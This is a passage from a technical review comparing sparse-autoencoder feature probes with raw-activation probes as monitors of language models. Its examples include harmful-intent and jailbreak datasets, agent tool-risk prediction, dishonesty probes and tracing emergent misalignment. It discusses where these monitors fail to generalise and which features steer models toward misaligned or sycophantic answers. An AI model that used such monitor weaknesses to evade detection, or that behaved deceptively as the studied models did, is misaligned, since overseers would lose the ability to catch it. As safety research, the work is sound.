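Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to study one concept in more depth: whether a user wants help with something harmful. They based the label on what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model refused.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, including both harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get the model to comply. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked for something harmless, such as a word count. A separate set of 3,850 prompts tested the probes under distribution shift. It drew on different sources, included innocent requests that look harmful, and used new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks.

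A linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted prompts. A probe on one autoencoder feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 features did nearly perfectly on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the shifted ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The suspected cause of the SAE probe's weaker results was that Google had trained the SAEs on ordinary text instead of real conversations. Training them further on chat data closed about half the gap to the raw probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAEs' data made no significant difference.

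Pooling mattered less here than in some other studies. Taking the maximum over tokens was only slightly better than using only the token that closes the user's turn, possibly because the model gathers information about the request at that token.

The SAE's reconstruction lost some of the information the probe needed. On prompts like those in the validation set, a linear probe trained on the reconstruction had an AUC only about 0.002 below the raw probe's. On the shifted prompts, its AUC was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the chat-trained one. With the original SAE, the probe misranked about one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with about one in 1,000 for the raw probe.

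Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the rest of the gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The SAE may also have features for coincidental patterns that work just as well as those for the real concept, so a sparse probe could just as easily use them instead. They guessed that several of these were true. They also considered that the labels might reflect the labellers' own idea of harm, but found this hard to reconcile with the raw probe's near-perfect results on new prompts.

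As in the 113-dataset study, features were useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated the classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Fixing this and other formatting differences probably helped the raw probe as well, so the final scores understate what the SAE contributed.

After this study and negative results elsewhere, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In one of those other results, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that raw linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

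### Would a perfect dictionary have done better?

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, argued that they tested two early hopes for SAEs: that features would represent concepts crisply, and that the features together would describe an activation completely. If both were true, Nanda argued, the SAE probes should have worked better.

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, disagreed. Marks argued that sparse probes on SAE features might not generalise substantially better than raw probes, even if the SAE perfectly divided activations into understandable features. In this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which might be false however good the SAE is. Marks therefore thought the negative results should lower confidence in interpretability more generally, not in SAEs in particular.

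Nanda replied that the harmful-intent study was only one of several reasons for losing confidence in SAEs, along with failures on other tasks and known faults such as absorption. Nanda would have accepted a feature probe that performed almost as well as the raw-activation probe, but thought a large gap suggested that the SAE hadn't found the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE was poor.

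Nanda's inference is strongest for the one-feature probe. If harmful intent were one of the model's own concepts, a perfect dictionary would have a feature for it, and a probe on that feature should at least fit the training data, but no one-feature probe did. However, the experiment doesn't refute Marks's point, because it can't show whether a perfect dictionary would beat a raw probe. The raw probe's AUC was already 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement.

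Tests on artificial activations, where researchers know the true concepts, give some evidence for each kind of probe. In *SynthSAEBench*, raw probes had an average AUC of 0.9999 on the 4,096 most common concepts, and even the best SAE detected concepts less accurately. Vague labels can't explain this gap, so it supports Nanda's view that current dictionaries are missing something. But in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests, a dictionary learned by sparse coding beat a raw linear probe on new combinations of concepts. A good enough dictionary can therefore improve generalisation when the label is one of the underlying concepts, but harmful intent may not be one of them.

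A reader of Smith and colleagues' report raised a different objection, that the model's own concept of harmful intent might mostly match people's but differ in some cases. An SAE that accurately represented the model's concept would then score worse on human labels, though it might better predict the model's behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse. This would be a reason to judge SAEs by another test, but someone building a monitor would still need a probe that matches the human labels.

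Marks thought a fairer test would let people choose which features a probe can use, based on their understanding of those features. The experiment in which a language model ranked eight features by relevance was a small version of this test. It produced modest gains on two of three datasets, which is too little evidence to settle the question.

### 500 concepts from the SAEs' own descriptions

The dictionaries in these studies might have lacked the concepts the researchers chose. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) largely avoided this problem by taking its concepts from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope features. It tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and two in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts and about 72 test texts. Some of the negative test texts used a related word in a different sense, to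 catch detectors that only recognise words.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means on raw activations | 0.942 |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| One SAE feature, chosen using the training labels | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| The SAE feature whose description named the concept | 0.695 |

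The feature whose description matched the concept detected it poorly, but about nine-tenths of the shortfall disappeared when the researchers used the labels to choose a feature instead. The dictionary therefore usually contained a fairly good detector, though often not the one whose description matched. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

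Difference of means outperformed the feature chosen by description by a wider margin when concepts were rare. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the feature had an average F1 between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on the model and layer, while difference of means scored between 0.90 and 0.93. Calling every text positive would have scored 0.67. When the researchers added 3,600 negatives, so that only about 1% of texts were positive, the feature's F1 fell to between 0.24 and 0.32, and that of difference of means fell to between 0.71 and 0.79. The researchers didn't report this test for features chosen with labels.

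The test texts make the supervised methods look somewhat better than they might in practice. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives, while the Gemma model under test wrote the ordinary negatives. A method trained on labels can learn to tell the two models' writing apart, but a feature chosen by its description can't. The high score for word counts suggests that the texts contained many clues to which model wrote them. The gap of 0.025 between the best raw method and the best label-chosen feature is safer evidence because both used the labels, though the raw method could fit differences in style more flexibly.

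*AXBENCH* also found SAEs weak at steering (changing a model's output by editing its activations). *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that finding, but steering and detection are different abilities. In *AXBENCH*, features chosen with labels detected concepts better than those chosen by description but were slightly worse for steering.

### Predicting what an AI agent will do

In *Beyond the Black Box* (May 2026), Tatsat and Shater of the bank Barclays tested probes for monitoring AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. One probe predicted whether the next step required a tool, such as a web search or a calculator. The other predicted whether the tool call would be low risk (such as looking something up), medium risk or high risk (such as sending an email). They trained the probes on one collection of agent tasks and also tested them on another benchmark without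 retraining.

| Prediction | Model | Raw probe | Feature probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, same collection | GPT-OSS 20B | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| Risk level, same collection | GPT-OSS 20B | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| Tool needed, new benchmark | GPT-OSS 20B | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| Risk level, new benchmark | GPT-OSS 20B | 52.2% | 46.6% |
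| | Gemma 3 27B | 52.9% | 43.7% |

The raw probe was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons. The feature probes' accuracy on risk levels also overstates how well they detect risk. About 89% of the tool calls in the GPT-OSS test were low risk, so the feature probe's 90.3% accuracy was only slightly better than always answering "low". Of the high-risk calls, the feature probe found 49 out of 69 (71%) and the raw probe found 64 out of 83 (77%). The two probes had slightly different test sets, so small differences between their results mean little.

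The design probably put the SAE features at a disadvantage. Tatsat and Shater averaged the activations of the last 32 tokens before passing them to the SAE, although SAEs are normally trained on single-token activations. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a firing threshold of 0.5 and a pre-activation of 6.4 on one token and 0 on the other 31. Its pre-activation on the averaged activation is 6.4/32 = 0.2, so it stays off. Running the SAE on each token and then averaging would have kept the signal. A linear probe on raw activations gives the same score whether the averaging happens before or after the probe is applied.

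Tatsat and Shater still prefer feature probes for their purpose, because an auditor can see which features contributed to a warning. How much this helps depends on the features. Several of the strongest risk features in Gemma were about passwords and logging in, which makes sense for tools that handle accounts. The strongest features for detecting whether a tool was needed included "punctuation, numbers, list sequences" and "legal and formal language", which help an auditor much less.

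### Training with one to ten positives

Kantamneni and colleagues made data scarce by reducing both classes, but a safety team might have thousands of ordinary examples and only a few of misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this imbalance with one to ten positive examples. They probed Gemma-2-9B for spam emails and Llama-3.3-70B for dishonest answers, using a benchmark that pressures the model to give them. For the honesty test, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure, so that the probes couldn't just detect ignorance.

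One experiment compared training probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training them on the few positives and all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 0.093 on spam and 0.034 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC nearly disappeared.

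The benefit also didn't clearly carry over to new text. On text messages, the extra negatives slightly improved the spam probes' average ranking, raising AUC by 0.012, but lowered recall by 0.031. A monitor with a strict limit on false alarms would therefore have caught less spam.

These averages cover the five best probes regardless of their input, so they measure the value of extra negatives, not of features. The two kinds of probe did differ when Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the real ones. Adding 10 or 20 times as many made probes worse on average, but feature probes kept improving. Linear probes on raw activations gained only moderately, and the benefit tapered off.

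This result suggests that feature probes may handle repetitive synthetic data better, but it comes from a single dataset and measures improvement rather than which probe was best. Spam is also a fairly easy concept for a language model. The researchers caution that their results may not extend to subtle or unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

### What the comparisons share, and their limits

Across these studies, feature probes were weakest when they used a single feature or when the test texts differed from the training texts. Using more features brought their performance closer to that of raw-activation probes, and choosing features by labels helped far more than choosing them by descriptions. When feature probes appeared to do better, the raw-activation probe had often used fewer tokens.

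These studies are not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the 113-dataset study and the harmful-intent study. Both studies used Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope SAEs, as did *AXBENCH* and the spam test, so a weakness in Gemma Scope could have affected most of the results. The tests on Llama and GPT-OSS make it less likely that such a weakness fully explains the results, but each of those tests had a design problem that may have put the SAE features at a disadvantage.

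The choice of layer may also have favoured raw probes. Kantamneni and colleagues used the layer where raw methods did best for every dataset. A concept could have one clear feature at another layer but only weak traces, though many of them, at the layer they used. A raw probe can add up many weak traces, but a probe limited to 16 features mostly can't.

Many of the tasks were too easy to show an advantage for either kind of probe. On 21 of the 46 datasets in the pooling test, a raw probe on the last token had an AUC of 0.99 or higher. This left feature probes little room to win, which partly explains their 8.7% win rate. The harmful-intent test was also too easy. A large loss would still be visible on an easy task, however, and the feature probes' losses on shifted prompts were large enough to matter.

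Most of the comparisons also rely on AUC or overall accuracy. Only one of them, by Tyagi and Heimersheim, measured recall at the kind of strict cut-off a monitor needs.

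## When have probes on features done better?

Several teams have reported feature probes that beat their raw-activation baselines, but most of those baselines were weaker than they needed to be. The two best-known examples are Anthropic's 2024 classifiers for bioweapons-related prompts and a 2025 personal-data detector that the interpretability company Goodfire built for the Japanese technology company Rakuten.

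### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts labelled harmful or harmless, then tested them on other synthetic sets and one human-written set. They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million features. When the feature probes used each feature's maximum over the prompt, they matched or slightly beat probes on raw activations on the synthetic sets. On the human-written prompts, probes on Sonnet's raw activations did slightly better. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that such an advantage for pooled features mostly disappears when the raw-activation probe is also given every token.

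The gap was largest on a set of synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewritten in encodings such as base64, where the feature probe's AUC was 0.96 and the raw probe's was 0.90. In one case, the raw probe's classification of a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia changed when the question was in text-message shorthand, but the feature probe's didn't. People had hoped that features would generalise in this way. The test is narrow, though, because only the form of the text changed and the underlying requests were still synthetic.

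The SAE's training data also helped. Bricken and colleagues oversampled synthetic biology text when they trained their dictionaries, and the dictionary in the translation test was trained on a mix that was 90% biology. Oversampling improved the feature probes on every set except the human-written one. The feature probe could therefore benefit from a large amount of unlabelled text on its subject, which a raw probe cannot use.

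They also tried decision trees, which classify a text through a series of yes-or-no checks. The trees did worse than logistic regression, but trees on features beat trees on raw activations. Some of that advantage is to be expected, because each check can use only one number. Suppose a concept is present whenever the first two numbers of an activation add up to more than 3. A tree on raw activations needs many checks to approximate that diagonal boundary, but if an SAE has a feature that adds the two numbers, a tree on features needs only one.

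Bricken and colleagues also trained a separate probe on the SAE's reconstruction error and gave its predictions to the feature classifier as an extra input. This closed the gap where features had done worse than raw activations. But the probe on the error alone did about as well as the probes on features or on full activations, which is odd if the error contains only what the SAE failed to capture. They guessed that the L1 penalty's shrinkage leaves part of each feature's contribution in the error, where a probe can read it, but they didn't investigate further. If the guess is right, a good probe on the error doesn't prove that the SAE missed the concept.

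Features were most useful for inspecting the training data. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. It was active in 10–15% of examples in three of the synthetic sets, and most of those examples were harmless. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic sets but stayed the same on the human-written one. Some of the feature probe's success on synthetic text therefore came from a pattern unrelated to harm. The researchers also used this feature to find a weakness in both kinds of classifier.

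### Goodfire's detector for Rakuten

Rakuten wanted to remove personal names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before those messages reached outside model providers. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), the team could not train on customers' real data, so it trained its probes on synthetic text and tested them on real messages in English and Japanese.

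The probes used activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the agent's main model. The SAE was trained on English and Japanese web text and had 32,768 features, eight for each number in the activation. The probe classified each token as one of the four types of personal data or "none". Missing an item was the most serious mistake, so Goodfire focused on recall. An "exact match" required the correct start and end for the whole item, such as a full address, while a "partial match" required at least half of its tokens.

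On real messages, the feature probe had the highest recall of any probe. Performance dropped most for the raw probes when the text changed from synthetic to real, with attention probes in between. DeBERTa, a small language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task, equalled the feature probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones. Goodfire responds that probes are easier to extend because adding a new one doesn't affect those already running.

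The post also reports a larger gap, between an F1 of 96% for the feature probe and 51% for the same Llama model when asked directly. This is good evidence for probing, but it doesn't show that features work better than raw activations, because neither score came from a probe on raw activations. The 10-fold to 500-fold cost savings over large commercial models likewise apply to both kinds of probe.

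Rakuten put the feature probe into service, and Goodfire calls it the first known use of SAEs in a company's guardrails. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, and its customer story, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, advertises its Ember platform. But Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said in a February 2026 interview, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, that probes on raw activations had done better "in many cases", including on hallucinations and harmful intent.

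The main comparison put raw activations at the disadvantage described above, because both probes were built from decision trees. The feature probe was a random forest and the raw probe used XGBoost, since each was the best of three classifiers for its input. Goodfire also ran a random forest on raw activations, which makes the classifiers the same but doesn't remove the disadvantage. Logistic regression, the third classifier, would have removed it, but it did worse than XGBoost on raw activations.

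The attention probes are a better control because they can combine all the numbers in an activation. Goodfire tuned them extensively, and they still had lower recall than the random forest on SAE features. However, one of these attention probes also took SAE features as input, so the choice of classifier made a difference even with the same kind of input. That choice may also account for some of the gap between features and raw activations.

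### Which of Goodfire's explanations have been tested?

Goodfire was surprised by its result and suggested four possible reasons. The shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger than in earlier studies, the dictionary was smaller, the probe labelled tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. Rakuten's messages are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test, but other work is relevant to most of these reasons.

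Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 datasets of jailbreaks, hidden instructions, harmful requests and ordinary text. The usual method trains and tests on different examples from the same datasets. Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC of the probe on raw activations fell from 0.996 under the usual method to 0.912 on the held-out datasets, where the feature probe's AUC was only 0.838.

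To see what the feature probe relied on, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after each dataset was left out:

retention = smallest value of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier but 0.2 when the Enron emails are left out, its retention is at most 0.1, and it was probably helping to recognise Enron emails. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features, depending on the model, were shortcuts of this kind. A classifier trained to name the dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time with features and 89% with raw activations. So the source of a text was easier to detect from features, the opposite of what better generalisation would require.

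The raw-activation probe used layer 31 and the feature probe used layer 27, but raw activations from layer 27 did about as well as those from layer 31. The fixed-strength L2 penalty on both probes is a more serious limitation. With 131,072 features, it doesn't use the main statistical advantage of a sparse basis, and a tuned L1 penalty might have narrowed the gap. Still, a large shift is not enough to favour features. Shift can't fully explain the Rakuten result either, since the feature probe also did better on synthetic text like its training data when that text included Japanese.

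**A smaller dictionary.** Goodfire reasoned that wide dictionaries split concepts into more pieces, which makes them harder to learn from a small training set. This is plausible, but probes on a narrower dictionary have done worse than raw probes elsewhere. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) reused 24 of the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, with a Gemma-2-9B SAE that has 16,384 features, fewer than five for each number in the activation. The best raw probe averaged 83.84% accuracy and the feature probe 81.66%, and the raw probe was ahead on 21 of the 24 tasks. In Goodfire's Japanese-only test, the feature probe did better even though the SAE had 32 features per number. Neither result isolates the effect of width, but both count against it as the main cause.

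No published test isolates the effect of token-level labels on how feature probes compare with raw-activation probes. Labeling each token does remove a familiar problem, because the detector can't gain from pooling features over a text. Goodfire's SAE is a small exception. It chose the active features for up to 128 tokens together, so whether a feature was active on one token depended slightly on the others.

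Goodfire has some direct evidence that feature probes do better in an unfamiliar language. On text like the training data, its feature probe did better in Japanese and in the mixed-language test but not in English. The Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so the language wasn't the only thing that changed. Anthropic's result on translated and encoded prompts also supports this. But the "living room" feature that failed on French text is a counterexample, and so are the shifted tests in which Tillman and Mossing's feature probes did worse than raw ones.

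*Qwen-Scope* (2026) built toxicity detectors from features found with English examples. They worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Transfer was better with the larger of two Qwen models. These results show that features don't solve the problem of transfer to distant languages, but without a raw probe for comparison, we can't tell whether they help.

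Deng gave a fifth explanation in the interview, that Rakuten's dataset was noisy and that features had shown no such advantage on good data. Goodfire tested label noise by giving 1% to 50% of the personal-data tokens the wrong type, for example marking a name as an address. Feature probes generally did better than probes on raw activations at every level of noise, even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues found the reverse on average when they flipped yes-or-no labels. But the tasks were different, and nearly all of Goodfire's noise tests used random forests, which suit features better than raw activations, so I think it is still open whether noisy labels favor features.

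### Hallucination detectors and other later results

Two later studies report large gains for features in detecting hallucinations, and both show why the baseline matters. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) looked for answers that contradict or go beyond the documents a model was given. Its detector, RAGLens, takes each feature's maximum activation over the answer and keeps the 1,000 features with the most information about the label. It then learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. On answers from Llama 2 7B in the RAGTruth benchmark, RAGLens had an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.746 for the best earlier method.

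The earlier methods differed from RAGLens in much more than their input, so Xiong and colleagues also ran their own pipeline on raw activations. Raw activations did about as well as features when the detector could use many inputs, but features did better when it could use only a few, especially on the two benchmarks that covered a single task. Most of the gain over earlier methods therefore seems to come from the rest of the pipeline. On the summarisation part of RAGTruth, the AUC fell from 0.819 to 0.751 when they replaced the maximum with the last token, and from 0.819 to 0.766 when they replaced the curves with logistic regression.

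They also explain why the maximum suits sparse features. Suppose a feature fires independently on each token, with probability p₁ in hallucinated answers and p₀ in faithful ones. If it rarely fires at all in an answer of T tokens, the information its maximum gives about the label is approximately

I ≈ [π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2)] × T(p₁ − p₀)² / p̄

where π is the share of hallucinated answers and p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₀. The information grows in proportion to T. If a feature fires on one token in 1,000 in hallucinated answers and one in 3,000 in faithful ones, its maximum over 100 tokens is about 100 times as informative as its value on a single token. The approximation breaks down for features that fire often, and it doesn't apply to raw activations, which are almost never exactly zero.

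With Llama 3.2 1B, RAGLens did better on all three benchmarks using the features' pre-activations than using their values after the firing threshold. On one benchmark, accuracy was 68.7% against 56.4%. The SAE therefore helped through its choice of directions, not its sparsity.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used 100 features from 13 layers of Gemma-2-9B, choosing those that pushed the model towards a wrong answer and away from the correct one. On questions like those in training, their method had an AUC of 0.929, compared with 0.844 for the best baseline, HaloScope. On a different set of questions, the AUCs were closer, at 0.804 and 0.789. The paper also gives two different accuracies for the full method on the original benchmark, 82.8% and 85.6%. HaloScope was designed to learn from unlabelled answers, and Chen and colleagues didn't train a raw probe on the same 13 layers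 with the same labels. Their results therefore show that a few well-chosen features can make a good detector, but not that they are better than raw activations.

In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David turned features into on/off values and combined them with simple logic, much as Anthropic's small trees did. The rules used an average of 3.8 features and reached 80.49% accuracy. On 8 of the 24 tasks, they beat every raw probe and the full feature probe. One rule, which sorts support tickets between IT and human resources, checks only whether either of two features fires. It scored 76.67%, compared with 70.79% for the best earlier probe.

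However, the rules could use every token and all 42 layers, while the other probes read only the last token at layer 20. When restricted to the same input, the rules averaged 74.02%. The rules scored 2.57 points higher than the full feature probe on tasks that depend on which concepts appear in the text, such as spotting spam, but 5.58 points lower on tasks about how sentences or ideas relate, such as recognising a paraphrase.

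Some papers claim benefits other than better detection. *Qwen-Scope* reports that its toxicity detectors reached 99% of their performance with a tenth of the labelled examples, but it has no raw probe for comparison, so we can't tell whether that is unusual. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used features to filter noise out of activations before computing a concept's direction. This often made the direction better at changing a model's output. They didn't measure detection, and they used 50 prompts per concept, so an improvement from 16% to 26% on sycophancy meant five more prompts.

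### The conditions behind the wins

Most of the raw-activation baselines in these studies had one of two disadvantages. Some used less information from the model than the feature probes did, as in *GateWatch* and in Gallifant and colleagues' comparison of whole-text features with a last-token probe. Others treated each number in an activation as meaningful by itself, by taking its maximum over the text, splitting on it in a decision tree, or selecting only a few numbers. These operations all suit features but mostly don't suit raw coordinates.

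The Rakuten result is the hardest to dismiss, because the attention probes had neither handicap. Like Anthropic in its test on translated prompts, Rakuten trained its probes on synthetic text and tested them on text in a different form. Both teams also used an SAE already trained on plenty of relevant unlabelled text, which was Japanese for Rakuten and biology for Anthropic. Smith and colleagues closed about half of their gap by training SAEs further on chat data. Features are therefore most worth trying when realistic labelled examples are scarce but unlabelled text from the right domain is plentiful, though nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

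The evidence for features is stronger when a detector can use only a few inputs, either because a person has to read the rule or because memory is limited. Xiong and colleagues found that features did better than raw activations in this setting, with the rest of the pipeline held fixed. But their raw baseline had to pick individual coordinates, and they didn't include a single learned direction in that comparison, although it also counts as one input.

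## What can features do when there are no labelled examples?

Training a probe on raw activations requires a named concept and labelled examples of it. An SAE learns its features from unlabelled text, so researchers can search its dictionary without labels, sometimes before they know what they are looking for. The dictionary gives them a list of candidate concepts and a detector for each, which they can choose by its description, but the list has proved more useful than the detectors.

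### Picking a detector by its description

Someone who wants to detect harmful requests could search Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their descriptions. GPT-4o-mini described one feature, from a 16,384-feature SAE on Google's Gemma-2B, as "negative descriptors associated with harmful or immoral actions". The feature could be used as a detector with only a cut-off, but its description suggests that it responds to condemning words such as "cruel", which people don't usually use when they ask how to poison someone.

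In *AXBENCH*, features picked by description did far worse than features picked with labels. Picking one feature takes few labels, so anyone who has even a few dozen should use the descriptions only to draw up a shortlist.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, distinguishes finding the concept that a given feature matches, as automatic descriptions do, from finding the features that match a given concept, which is what a detector needs. Baker's method for the second task, built for an image generator, uses masks as labels to mark which parts of each picture contain the object. Another model draws the masks from the object's name, so no person has to label anything.

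Synthetic examples also work for text. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples in *AXBENCH*, and raw probes trained on them beat even the features picked with labels. Anyone who can name a concept can therefore usually get labelled examples of it, even if only synthetic ones, and train a raw probe. Features have a clear advantage mainly when nobody can name the concept yet.

### Discovering concepts and acting on known ones

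In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this distinction explains the mixed record of SAEs. Results have been disappointing on tasks such as probing and steering, where the researcher chooses the concept in advance, but encouraging on tasks where the researcher is trying to discover the concept.

One reason for the difference is that discovery can work even with poor recall. The earlier "harmful request" feature was a bad detector that fired on only 19 of 100 harmful prompts and on one harmless prompt. But suppose a company uses it to compare this month's 10,000 prompts with last month's, which contained no harmful ones. The feature's count rises from about 1 to 20, and anyone who reads those 20 prompts will see what has changed.

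Raw activations can also show that two sets of texts differ, since subtracting one set's average activation from the other's gives a direction. But that direction mixes everything that changed, perhaps the topic, the language and the number of question marks. A dictionary separates these differences into features that a person can read one by one. Kantamneni and colleagues used a feature in a similar way to find mislabelled sentences.

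In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use this idea to generate hypotheses from texts that each have a known outcome, such as how many people clicked on a headline or which party a speaker in the US Congress belonged to. They train an SAE on embeddings (single vectors that each represent a whole text), select the features that best predict the outcome, and have a language model describe them. Each description is a hypothesis, which the language model then tests on other texts. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods, with far less computation.

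This still needs an outcome for every text. What it doesn't need is a list of concepts that might explain the outcome.

Discovery can produce false positives and miss concepts. Among 16,384 unrelated features, about 164 will pass a 1% significance test by chance, so a pattern found in one set of texts needs checking on another. Missed concepts are harder to notice, because if the dictionary has no feature for the concept that matters, the search returns other features without any indication of the gap. SAEs trained from different random seeds can share fewer than half their features, so searching a second SAE is an easy partial remedy.

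### How OpenAI traced misaligned outputs

Some of the best evidence that features help with discovery comes from models that behave badly for unclear reasons. In "emergent misalignment", fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In earlier work, OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing a model's features before and after fine-tuning, keeping those that changed most, and testing each by steering. This method requires two closely related models, and the features that change most don't necessarily cause the behaviour.

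Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, work with a single model. They take prompts that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and ask which features made the bad answer more likely. The direct test would be to replace the activation's component along a feature's decoder direction with its usual value, then measure how much less probable the bad answer becomes. With about two million features, that is too many runs, so they estimate the effect from a gradient:

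δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, a is the activation at one token of the prompt, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g measures how the loss on the answer changes as the activation changes, and a lower loss means a more probable answer.

Suppose the activation along d is 3, compared with an average of 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2. Then δ for that answer is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. If each extra unit raises the loss on the good answer by 0.1, δ for the good answer is −0.2. The difference, 0.6, estimates how much the feature shifted the model towards the bad answer over the good one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this difference over all the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of answers.

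Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the prompt's activations are identical and only the gradients differ. A probe on those activations would give both answers the same score. The formula treats the dictionary as a list of two million directions and leaves out the SAE's encoder and firing thresholds, so it doesn't matter if a feature often fails to fire on its concept.

The first test used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, with 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. The researchers took the 100 features that differed most between the aligned and misaligned answers and checked which output tokens each feature's direction most resembled, which included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". They then steered with each feature, suppressing it in the misaligned model and adding it to a separate, well-behaved one, and GPT-5 graded the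 answers.

These 100 features had a larger average effect than the 100 that the older method selected, and more of them changed the behaviour. Both results held in a second test, on 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

The same feature ranked first in both tests. Adding it to the well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tried. GPT-5 described the answers produced by steering with it as provocative and aggressive, but described the texts that activate it most as "long-form political argumentation", so someone searching the descriptions for a cause of bad health advice would have missed it.

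The bad behaviour was already known before the method found a cause for it, and sorting the answers into pairs took a judgement about each one, so this isn't quite a case of having no labels. Steering a well-behaved model shows only that a feature *can* produce the behaviour. The suppression tests are better evidence that some of the features were contributing in the misaligned model. The comparison was between two ways of ranking features, so it didn't test whether a direction computed without an SAE would have steered the models as well, though such a direction would have been harder to interpret.

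### Switching off a confound

A dictionary can also help when labels exist but don't separate the concept from something else. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman. The labels fit gender exactly as well as profession, so training on this set alone can't determine which one the classifier should use.

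Their method, SHIFT, looks for the features that most affect the classifier's output. A person reads the texts that activate each one and marks those that have nothing to do with the task, such as features for "she" or for women's names. The researchers then switch these off. In the simplest case, where the classifier w reads the same layer as the SAE, the new score is

w · x − Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

with the sum running over the marked features. If a biography scores 5 for "nurse" and a feature for female pronouns contributes 3 of that, the new score is 2.

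They tested the classifier on biographies in which both professions had equal numbers of men and women. On Pythia-70M, a very small model, it named the right profession about 62% of the time before the edit and 88% after it. Retraining the classifier with the features switched off raised this to 93%. That matched training on balanced data, with a person's judgement about a modest number of features replacing the missing labels.

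Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work about as well. It is much simpler and doesn't require access to the model's activations. SHIFT should have the advantage when the confound is hard to express as a list of words, such as a tone or a style of argument, or when nobody notices it until they read the features. A test on gender can't show either advantage, because everyone knows about the confound beforehand and English marks it with a handful of words.

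The edit can also leave part of a confound in place because it doesn't change the reconstruction error, which contained most of the signal for Tiwari and colleagues' cheating probe. Baker checks for this by switching off the features for an object, then running a raw probe for that object on the edited activations. The raw probe can detect the object through features that the search missed. The edit has to be strong enough that the probe detects at most 5% of the cases it detected before. Even then, later parts of the model can restore the concept, so the final output needs testing too.

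### Neurons as ready-made detectors

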